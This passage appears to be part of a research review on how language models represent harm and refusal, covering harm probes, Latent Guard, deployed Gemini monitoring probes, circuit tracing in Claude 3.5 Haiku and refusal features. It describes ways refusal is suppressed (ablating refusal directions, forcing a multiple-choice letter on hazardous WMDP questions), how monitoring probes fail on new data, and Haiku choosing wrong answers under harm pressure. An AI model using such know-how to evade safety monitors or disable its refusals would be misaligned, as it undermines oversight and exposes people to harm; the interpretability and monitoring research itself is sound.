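This probe classifies familiar data perfectly, flags the harmless rewrites as harmful, recovers after paraphrasing and misses harmful requests in a new collection. These are the main results Wang and colleagues report, and they occur here even though the model's first coordinate is never wrong. The difference of means has the same flaw as the trained probe, so the harmfulness direction could also reflect sentence form. If both groups contained the two sentence forms in equal proportions, form would cancel out of the difference, leaving only harm.

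Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the models have a better feature. They asked three models whether each request was harmful, and the answers were 96.5 to 100% correct on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They conclude that the models understand harm and that probes fail to use this understanding. The answers can't depend on quirks of a probe's training set, but they could depend on alarming words, which are common in AdvBench. The harmless rewrites and XSTest would be a better test of the models' answers, but Wang and colleagues report results only on the four easier collections.

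They also plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation and found that harmful requests lay close to their harmless rewrites. They take this as a sign that the models' representations mainly reflect structure. That may well be true of the largest differences between activations, but a direction that accounts for little of the total variation could still encode harm. The patching results for OLMo suggest that the size of a difference poorly predicts how much the model uses it.

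### How the two methods differ

Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its average score is above zero. It differs from Wang and colleagues' probes in several ways that could affect how well it generalises.

| | Probes of Wang and colleagues | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Last token of the prompt | Last token of the user's text |
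| Layer | Mainly the last | Average over all layers |
| Harmful examples | One collection at a time | AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench |
| Harmless examples | Usually Alpaca or Dolly | Alpaca and the XSTest questions that the model answered |
| Boundary | Fitted to the training data | Equal similarity to the two centres |

Wang and colleagues don't state whether they wrapped the requests in a chat template. If they did, they read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by whether the model refuses them. If they didn't, they read the end of the user's text, but without the formatting a chat model normally receives.

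Even if the probes detected refusal, that would not explain their failures. Chat models refuse nearly everything in AdvBench, so a probe that detected refusal should have flagged most of it and should not have flagged requests about making bread. The activations at either position therefore probably contained a signal that would have worked better than the one the probes learned.

The choice of layer and classifier seems to matter less. On Qwen2.5 14B, a probe on a middle layer detected 46.0% of AdvBench, compared with 43.4% for one on the last layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the middle layer did worse than the last (31.7% against 41.7%). Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network left accuracy on the harmless rewrites at about 23 to 30% in the smallest Gemma model. Base and chat models gave similar results.

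The training examples are the most plausible cause. Latent Guard's harmless centre includes XSTest questions with alarming words, so those words are less useful for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its harmful examples come from several collections, so the quirks of any one collection are less likely to be mistaken for signs of harm.

### Latent Guard on refused harmless and accepted harmful requests

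Latent Guard's most informative results are for harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts. Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of requests that each classified correctly.

| Model | Refused harmless: Latent Guard | Refused harmless: Llama Guard 3 | Accepted harmful: Latent Guard | Accepted harmful: Llama Guard 3 |
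|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 84.4 | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |

Llama Guard's figures vary because each model refuses and accepts different requests, so each row uses a different test set. A detector that ignored the content of the requests would average 50% across the two groups. Latent Guard averages 97% in Llama 2, 69% in Llama 3 and 73% in Qwen2. The Llama 2 result fits a model that has a stable representation of harm but doesn't always act on it. In the other two models, Latent Guard missed over 40% of the harmful requests that the model accepted. The models may not have represented the harm, or the score may have been too crude to detect it.

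The results on refused harmless requests could also depend on wording. All of these requests come from XSTest, as do many of the examples behind the harmless centre, so a detector that recognised the style of XSTest's questions would do well. If Latent Guard passed XSTest's safe questions and flagged the matching unsafe ones, style could not explain the result, but Zhao and colleagues don't report this comparison. The accepted harmful requests aren't wholly new data either, because they come mainly from Sorry-Bench, which also supplied some of the refused requests for the harmful centre.

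Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on two unfamiliar datasets, and it performed poorly. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to chatbots, the Qwen2 version flagged 34.0% of unsafe messages and 19.9% of safe ones, and the Llama 3 version performed similarly. The Llama 2 version flagged 72.7% of unsafe messages but also 64.7% of safe ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Llama Guard 3 flagged 47.2% of unsafe messages and 7.4% of safe ones.

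The other dataset, from OpenAI, consists mostly of text that isn't a clear instruction, such as abusive comments, sorted into eight categories of harm. The Llama 2 version detected 80 to 94% of the harmful texts in each category, the Llama 3 version 25 to 53% and the Qwen2 version 20 to 51%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 does better because it represents different kinds of harm more similarly, so a new kind lies closer to the harmful centre. The ToxicChat results suggest that the Llama 2 version does better because it flags most unfamiliar text. A false alarm rate for the OpenAI dataset could settle this, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

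Zhao and colleagues raised detection in the Qwen2 version to between 83 and 95% by adding to the harmful centre a small number of harmful texts from the OpenAI dataset, for example 50 from the sexual content category. If so few examples from one category also improve detection of violence and self-harm, the centre may have moved towards harm in general or towards the style of the new dataset. In the second case, that style would have become a sign of harm, because the harmless centre gained no texts from the dataset. The same confusion between harm and the source of the text affected the probes of Wang and colleagues.

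### Varying alarming words and harm independently

A better experiment would vary alarming words and actual harm independently, with sentence form held constant. It needs four kinds of request.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | How to kill a person | How to kill a Python process |
| Ordinary words | Mixing two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas | Mixing two colours of paint |

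Let $s_{hw}$ be the average score of a harm probe, where $h$ is 1 for harmful requests and $w$ is 1 for requests with alarming words. The effects of harm and of words are then

$$E_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(s_{11} - s_{01}) + (s_{10} - s_{00})\bigr], \qquad
E_{\text{words}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(s_{11} - s_{10}) + (s_{01} - s_{00})\bigr].$$

If the probe tracks meaning, $E_{\text{harm}}$ should be large, $E_{\text{words}}$ should be close to zero, and the two differences in $E_{\text{harm}}$ should be similar. If harm raises the score only when alarming words are present, the probe may be detecting harmful uses of particular words.

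XSTest supplies only requests with alarming words, so it can't separate the effect of harm from the effect of those words. Wang and colleagues' rewrites can't either, because they change both together. Harmful requests in ordinary words are the hardest to collect and the most informative, because no single word marks them as harmful.

The experiment would also need several sources for each kind of request, and it should test the probe on words absent from its training data. Measuring refused and accepted requests of each kind at both the instruction-final and the prompt-final token would show whether harm and refusal remain separate when wording is controlled. This control matters for interpreting the low cosine between the two directions, because refusals of XSTest questions may partly reflect alarming words. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) compared four such groups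 in two small models and found that refusal depended more on harm than on alarming words. Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal relies on a feature separate from harm, because over-refusals triggered by keywords had inflated the apparent separation.

A narrower test varies whether a question is harmful while keeping the alarming words the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest's safe and unsafe questions together, so the same alarming words appeared in both groups. For each test, he held out one type of safe question and its unsafe counterparts, so the probe had not seen that type's alarming words in training.

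In four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier reached 0.73, and the probes beat it on every held-out type in every model. Cues in the text therefore account for some of the separation, but the activations contain more information about harm than these simple text classifiers could extract. Probes trained on the instruction-tuned versions reached 0.90 to 0.95.

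The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. The probes' AUC was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B, the margin was only 0.03, with overlapping intervals. At their default boundary, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but also 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

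A boundary chosen on one dataset also worked poorly on the other. When Tsatsos set the boundary to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe questions, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic requests. The probe for the largest model caught 34%, although its AUC on OR-Bench was 0.84. A probe can therefore rank requests fairly well but classify them very poorly at a fixed boundary, so the boundary may explain some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

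*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a more negative result. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUC of harm probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. Dependence on keywords alone cannot explain this drop, because a probe that had only lost its evidence would fall to 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs, so removing the words must have left or created some other difference that the probe scored in the wrong direction. In a small pilot, training on pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent made the probes more robust, which again suggests that the choice of training examples limits what a probe learns.

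### Harm probes in deployed systems

A monitoring probe can be useful without showing that the model has a concept of harm, as long as it keeps working on new requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Vocabulary is a particularly poor guide to harmfulness in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask about the same software, flaws and tools. The training data therefore included "hard negatives", harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

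The probes had trouble with long inputs after training on short ones. One reason is dilution. If $k$ tokens in an input of $n$ each score $c$ and the rest score zero, the average is $kc/n$, which shrinks as harmless text is added. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions $v_i$ and adding the results:

$$f = \sum_i \max_j \; v_i \cdot y_j ,$$

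where $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has transformed it. This generalised better to long inputs, but good results on the other kinds of new data also required more varied training examples.

A probe that relies on its highest-scoring tokens could be more sensitive to isolated keywords. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in several existing probes, most of which flagged harmless questions about how to progress in *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a virus. It proposes using evidence from a wider stretch of text. However, a token's activation also reflects the words before it, so a high score on "virus" doesn't necessarily mean the probe ignores the rest of the question.

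Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at a small fraction of the cost. They also tested a combined system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This system had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

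*When Benchmarks Lie*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B with the same model prompted as a judge. The researchers trained the probe on 17 of 18 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The post reports that the probe did better in every category, but its own table shows that the prompted model did better on direct harmful requests. The prompted model detected 85.2% of these, and the probe 64.7% or 69.7% depending on the threshold, with similar rates of false alarms. This fits the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that a model can recognise harm that a probe misses. The probe did much better at finding malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables (at least 53.1%, against 7.1%), but that is a different task from judging how harmful a request is.

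If a model recognises more harm when asked, asking might also make that harm easier to detect from its activations. David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate* on three recent open models. They appended a short instruction to classify the input, read the probe at the end of the instruction, and then removed the instruction so that it didn't affect the reply. Adding the instruction raised the probe's average AUC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.6 in Qwen3.5 9B, where the AUC was already close to its maximum.

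The instruction worked about as well when it named the classes "A" and "B" as when it named them "malicious" and "benign". The improvement therefore doesn't depend on mentioning harm, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect true harmfulness. In Gemma, the instruction raised the AUC on a held-out source from 0.74 to 0.93, apparently by making the directions for different sources more similar. In Llama, the AUC was already 0.93 without the instruction, whereas Wang and colleagues found a collapse in the same model. The two figures measure different things, but David and Fomin also trained on many sources at once, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on the form of any one source.

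Shortcuts may not explain all of the drop in performance on new data. David and Fomin report that an earlier study by Fomin found a gap of 8 to 16 AUC points between familiar and unseen datasets. The sparse autoencoder features that identified particular datasets did not cause this gap.

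## How knowledge of specific dangers feeds the recognition of harm

Harmful requests in ordinary words are hard to collect, but studying even one can show how a model recognizes the danger. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines one such request in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. It readily advertises either product alone. No single word in the request is alarming, so the refusal must depend on something the model has learned about the combination.

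### How circuit tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing, a method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Individual neurons in a language model tend to take part in many unrelated functions, which makes a computation hard to follow neuron by neuron. The method therefore replaces the model's MLPs with a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

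The reproduction is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the model's own run. The input to each feature is then a sum of separate contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the error terms. A source feature $s$ contributes to a target feature $t$ the amount

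$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature that is inactive on a prompt contributes nothing, even if its connections are strong.

The researchers start from a word in the reply, trace the contributions to it backwards, discard the minor ones and group features with related meanings by hand. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace showed "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". This trace describes the replacement network, so they test it by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

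Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are successes. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it also can't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another.

### From two cleaning products to a refusal

Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced its refusal to write the advertisement back from the word "I". Features for the words "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia" activated features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. The danger features activated features for harmful requests in general, which activated features for refusing and then the word "I". They describe the boundary between the harmful-request and refusal features as fuzzy. Features that mark the text as a conversation between a human and an assistant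 also contributed to the refusal.

Another group of features promotes warning the user. The assistant and refusal features normally inhibit this group, and the researchers attribute this inhibition to training that favours a standard apology over a warning. They then suppressed three of the feature groups in the original model, one at a time.

| Features suppressed | Effect inside the model | Reply |
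|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Refusal and warning features weakened | The advertisement, followed eventually by a warning |
| Harmful requests in general | Immediate refusal suppressed, knowledge of the danger still present | Closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant conversation | Default refusal suppressed, warning features no longer inhibited | An immediate warning |

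The first result shows that the refusal depended on features for this specific danger. The warning came back because the suppression did not apply to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own reply. The second result is the most relevant to whether harm recognition and refusal are separate, because the model no longer refused at once but its knowledge of the danger still shaped what it wrote. The third result also separates knowledge of danger from the usual refusal, and it fits Zhong and Li's finding that a model's persona affects whether the model refuses.

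The suppression went further than removing the features, because it set them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Such values may not occur in ordinary use, so the replies could partly reflect an unnatural state. The example also doesn't show how much the model understands about the chemicals. Warnings against mixing bleach and ammonia are common, and the danger features could activate because the model learned to associate the pair with those warnings, even if it doesn't understand the chemistry.

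A second example gives better evidence that Haiku responds to more than particular words. When a user asks how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" combine to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate the harmful-request features. In a related case, Haiku wrote the word "bomb" before it had connected the word with the user's request to make one. Features related to bombs were active, but the harmful-request features were at most weakly active. Lindsey and colleagues then activated a feature for making a bomb at that word, at ten times its later strength. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the word "bomb" alone never raised the probability of refusal above 6%, at any strength they tried. The alarming word was therefore not enough in this case, and the model also had to connect it with what the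 user wanted to do.

### From many dangers to one kind of request

Lindsey and colleagues also used circuit tracing to estimate the connections between features that hold across prompts. They traced these connections back from a general harmful-request feature and found features for particular kinds of harm, including assassination, blackmail and criminals.

Features for specific dangers are mostly active in text like pretraining data, such as a passage about backdoors in hacked software, while harmful-request features are typically active in conversations where a human asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate, which is the format of fine-tuning data. Feature dictionaries that the researchers trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects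 these to a new, general concept of a harmful request, which triggers refusal.

They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. It shows where the features are active in the finished model, which is an imperfect guide to when the model acquired them. The lack of refusal features in the pretraining dictionaries is also hard to interpret, because a dictionary trained on few conversations is unlikely to learn a feature that is active only in conversations, even if the model had that feature before fine-tuning.

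It is also unclear how much a model's representations of different dangers converge before it refuses. Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's processing of 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that repeatedly influenced its refusals. These features were strongly connected and loosely grouped by meaning, so the researchers think refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. This agrees with the families of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, and with the two directions for different categories of harm in *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*. But the number of features may overstate the number of distinct concepts involved, because the kind of network used to find them can split one concept into several similar features.

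### Whether the refusal direction represents harm

Lindsey and colleagues propose that the refusal direction of earlier studies may represent harm in general more than refusal by the assistant. In Haiku, suppressing the general harmful-request features prevented an immediate refusal, much as removing the refusal direction does in other models. Alternatively, they suggest that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in earlier studies, so that an intervention would have to come at an earlier stage to affect refusal.

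Their proposal is plausible for the direction that Arditi and colleagues used, which probably mixes $H$ with $R$. If the proposal also held for the refusal direction of Zhao and colleagues, the two directions they reported as separate would represent an early and a late stage of harm recognition, and refusal would come after both.

Results from the reply inversion task count against this reading of Zhao and colleagues' direction, because subtracting the direction tended to make the model call harmless requests harmful. Over-refusal is harder to interpret, because a question about killing the lights might activate Haiku's general harmful-request features even if no feature for a specific danger is active. The model would then have refused because it misjudged the request at the general stage. Measuring the harmful-request features on over-refused questions, and on harmful requests that the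 model accepts, would show whether the features track harm or refusal.

The advertisement experiment supports a somewhat different separation from the one Zhao and colleagues describe, between knowledge of a particular danger and the general classification of a request as harmful. Only the general classification seems closely tied to refusal.

### Features upstream of refusal in a small model

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, used a simpler method to look for the same kind of connection in Gemma 2 2B. They measured refusal as the distance of the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15, at the prompt-final token. They then calculated which small changes at layer 5 would increase that measure most. If $d_i$ is the direction of sparse autoencoder feature $i$, its score at one token is

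$$g_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_{h_5} R, \qquad R = \hat v_{\text{refusal}} \cdot h_{15} .$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_5} R$ points in the direction that raises $R$ fastest, so $g_i$ is large when adding the feature would strongly increase refusal. They summed the scores over all tokens in the prompt.

They wrote three harmless requests that Gemma accepts but comes close to refusing. One asked for a strategy for hugging a person, another how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and the third how to get a client to pay for a service. The highest-scoring features mostly represented ways each request could be harmful, including sexual content for the hug, death and infectious disease for the experiment, and scams for the payment. For the hug, the features with the most negative scores represented friendly readings, such as greetings and farewells.

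Adding one of the high-scoring features to the prompt's tokens made Gemma refuse, and the stated reason changed with the feature. With the "infectious disease" feature, it declined to help with an experiment that might involve a dangerous pathogen. With the "scam" feature, it refused to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal measure.

A reader objected that Gemma may have begun each refusal first and justified it afterwards. The experiment partly answers this, because Gemma gave different reasons for refusing the same request depending on the feature. In the payment example, adding the refusal direction instead produced a refusal that still described charging for a service as a legitimate business practice, so the "scam" feature clearly changed how Gemma described the request. The laboratory example is less clear, because the refusal direction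 also led Gemma to mention that bacteria can cause serious illness.

The gradient shows which features would increase refusal if they were more active. The score doesn't depend on how active a feature is on the prompt, unlike a contribution in circuit tracing, and Gemma accepted all three requests without intervention. The study therefore shows that features for specific dangers can lead to refusal in Gemma, but not that they cause the model's ordinary refusals. Lee and colleagues also caution that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily and that three handwritten requests are not a representative sample.

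### Harm features and dangerous words

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether harm features drive refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on requests the models normally refuse. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the ten features most similar to the refusal direction at each layer, and from these kept the 20 with the strongest estimated effect on the start of a refusal.

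Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. The researchers classed these as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the harm features strongly affected both the refusal features and the probability that the reply would begin with "I". The random comparison sets contained 100 times as many features as the harm sets.

| Model | Fall in refusal features: harm features suppressed | Fall in refusal features: random features suppressed | Fall in probability of "I": harm features suppressed | Fall in probability of "I": random features suppressed |
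|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that features specific to some kinds of harm help activate features common to all of them. It is weaker evidence that the common features represent refusal. A feature like Haiku's general harmful-request feature would appear in every category, so this method would count it as a refusal feature. Yeo and colleagues also considered only features similar to the refusal direction, which makes overlap between the categories more likely and excludes any harm feature perpendicular to that direction. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the main harm signal is nearly perpendicular to it.

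Yeo and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders trained on base models to chat models. They checked that this transfer works reasonably well, but Lindsey and colleagues found few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text. If that is also true of Gemma and Llama, the features that Yeo and colleagues classed as refusal may be more general concepts that the chat models use in refusing. Yeo and colleagues describe the common features in Llama as related to compliance and approval.

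The most influential harm features often closely matched the token they were active on. A feature for explosives that is active on the word "bomb" could represent a danger or only the word's topic, and suppressing it would weaken refusal either way. The same uncertainty affects harm probes. A request like the bleach advertisement would be a better test of both.

Yeo and colleagues found a partial separation between harm and refusal in one comparison, between harmful requests that the models accepted and more explicit versions that they refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker in the accepted requests and the harm features only 10% weaker, as one would expect if the model still registered most of the harm. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker, so much of the harm signal was also missing. Most of that difference came from the closing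 tokens of the chat template, where refusal features are strongest, which suggests that some of Gemma's "harm" features also take part in refusal.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Counting refusals misses any other effect of harm recognition on a model's answers. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for such effects in 129 questions with two possible answers. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model still chose an answer in these cases. Goel and colleagues call this harm pressure. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat the results in this collection as preliminary.

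The model had not simply lost track of the right answer. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, although it was weaker than before. The problem arose in attention heads that normally pick out the correct option. A head assigns each option a score that depends on features where the model is choosing and features on the option itself. Leaving out terms that don't matter here, the score for option $n$ is

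$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_{i,j} q_i\, W_{ij}\, k_j(n) ,$$

where $q_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the point of choice, $k_j(n)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on the option, and $W_{ij}$ is fixed by the head. A positive weight draws attention to the option and a negative one reduces it.

Goel and colleagues found a negative interaction between features that detect harm and a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects harm and offers something safer. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no interaction with the features for correct answers, so it reduces attention to options that carry a harm signal, whether or not they are correct. Subtracting the feature raised accuracy to 93%.

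Changing the harm signal worked less consistently. Weakening a harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the correct answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Under the formula, both changes should help, because the choice depends on which option has the stronger harm signal. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so suppressing one feature leaves most of the assessment in place.

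In this experiment, harm recognition changed the answer through a feature associated with refusal, even though the model did not refuse. The two signals are separate, but the interaction multiplies them, so neither has this effect without the other. It is less clear that Haiku deliberately withheld the right answer. A model that chose at random would score about 50%, and one that consistently avoided the correct option would score much lower. The researchers report that attention scores for the two options became similar, with the wrong option's score often slightly higher, which fits interference at least as well as a strategy. Repeating each question with its options in a different order would help show whether the model avoids a particular answer or only loses its preference for the correct one.

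The same "refuse and redirect" feature also interacted negatively with a feature for lists of medical symptoms, to which the model often responds by recommending a doctor. The mechanism may therefore cover other cases where a model learns in post-training not to answer directly, including some where the user intends no harm. The harmful statements did not affect Haiku's base model, which answered every question correctly.

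### Hazardous questions in multiple-choice form

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found a different result when the questions themselves were hazardous and nobody stated a harmful purpose. The study tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It compared the original questions with open-ended versions that had no answer options.

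Across repeated attempts at the open-ended questions, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. In multiple-choice form, both models almost always chose an answer, even on questions they had mostly refused when open-ended. They were about as accurate on those questions as on questions they never refused. If recognising danger had made the models choose wrong answers, as it apparently did in Haiku, they should have been less accurate on the questions they tended to refuse.

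The refusal signal was also much weaker in multiple-choice form. For open-ended questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions with answer options, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts and far below the 0.34 for a set of clearly harmful prompts. The Qwen results were similar but weak, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat them only as suggestive.

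In Llama, disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing an answer letter raised the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusal, but a rise to 5% accounts for only a small part of the difference between the formats. In Qwen, disabling the heads did not restore refusal.

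Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice format keeps the refusal process from starting. They did not measure a harmfulness direction, so the models may have recognised the danger and answered anyway, or the format may have weakened recognition as well. Their refusal measure for Llama could partly reflect harm recognition as well as refusal, because they took it at the marker that closes the user's turn, directly after the instruction-final token, where both may be present. Measuring the harmfulness direction at the end of each question, with harmless multiple-choice questions for comparison, would show whether the format weakened recognition.

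The two multiple-choice studies differ in their models and in what could signal harm. Haiku received an explicit statement of harmful intent, while the WMDP questions resemble an exam, where a question about a dangerous pathogen is normal. A model could represent the subject as dangerous and still reasonably estimate that the request is not very harmful. Adding the same statements of intent to the WMDP questions, and testing Haiku without them, would separate the effect of the user's intent from that of the dangerous subject.

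## What pretraining supplies and what safety training adds

Lindsey and colleagues suggested that a model learns about many separate dangers in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general concept of a harmful request. Their evidence came from a finished model. Tracking the representations during training is a more direct test, which is possible with OLMo 3 because its developers released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intermediate stages. Reblitz-Richardson used these checkpoints in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* to trace moral content and refusal from early pretraining to the final chat model.

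### Moral content and refusal during OLMo 3's training

Reblitz-Richardson measured the three-dimensional moral subspace at 25 stages of training and compared each measurement with the subspace at the end of pretraining. The cosine similarity was 0.869 at step 1,000 and rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, then lowered it to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. It stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning.

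The cosine of 0.869 at step 1,000 is the most informative value, because checkpoints near the end of pretraining are bound to resemble the final one. After 1,000 steps a model has probably learned little beyond common words and phrases, so the high cosine suggests that much of the subspace reflects vocabulary and subject matter, though Reblitz-Richardson cites separate experiments in which models learned moral content from how words combine, not only from which words appear. But the direction that accounts for most of the difference between moral and neutral texts has almost no effect on OLMo's judgement or refusal. If that direction largely determines the cosine, the content the model uses could develop later. Probe accuracy can't show whether it does, because it was 100% at every stage.

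Reblitz-Richardson describes the effect of fine-tuning as a rotation that leaves moral content intact. The number of effective dimensions did stay the same, but the cosine of 0.757 could reflect either a rotation or a partial replacement. About 57% of the squared length (0.757²) is shared with the earlier form, and the rest could be old content in a new direction or new content. Tracking an unrelated concept through the same checkpoints would show whether fine-tuning changed moral content in particular or the activations as a whole.

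For refusal, Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction in the base model using the same contrast that produced the chat model's refusal direction. The two directions had a cosine of 0.155 (95% interval 0.147 to 0.162), while 95% of random directions drawn to match the model's own pattern of variation had a cosine below 0.070. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly (0.99), so noise doesn't explain the low cosine between the two models.

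The preprint contrasts this 0.155 with the 0.999 for moral content, but the 0.155 comes from comparing a base model with a chat model, and the 0.999 comes from comparing two stages of pretraining. The table lists the two comparisons separately.

| | Compared with the end of pretraining | Base model compared with chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace | 0.869 at step 1,000, rising to 0.999 | 0.757 |
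| Refusal contrast | 0.93, rising to 1.0 over 13 late checkpoints | 0.155 |

Both representations settle during pretraining, and the large difference appears only after post-training. The conclusion that post-training mostly builds the refusal direction anew therefore still holds under the fairer comparison. Across the 13 checkpoints, the precursor's cosine with the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the precursor showed no sign of approaching its later form. In the chat model, the refusal direction is among the 10% of directions along which activations vary least, whereas the precursor is at about the 37th percentile of variance.

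The precursor may represent harm more than refusal. Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests, so the same contrast in a base model probably captures whatever distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The precursor also overlapped with the moral subspace slightly more than the baseline (0.33 against 0.291), while the chat model's refusal direction overlapped less than its own baseline (0.14 against 0.26). If the precursor mainly represents harm, its low cosine with the later refusal direction is further evidence that the harm and refusal signals differ.

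The harmfulness direction lies partly outside the moral subspace and, as the patching results showed, carries more of the refusal effect in OLMo than the subspace does. The checkpoint results therefore don't establish when the direction forms. Zhao and colleagues propose following it through training to learn how safety mechanisms develop. For now, the best evidence in these studies comes from finished base models, where Tsatsos's probes separated XSTest's safe and unsafe questions nearly as well as in instruction-tuned models. Much of the information a harm probe detects is therefore present before post-training begins.

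### Refusals from base models

Base models can refuse harmful requests without post-training. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, which refused 48% on average. The corresponding chat models refused 90%. Removing the refusal direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models eliminated nearly all of their refusals. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism those two models already had.

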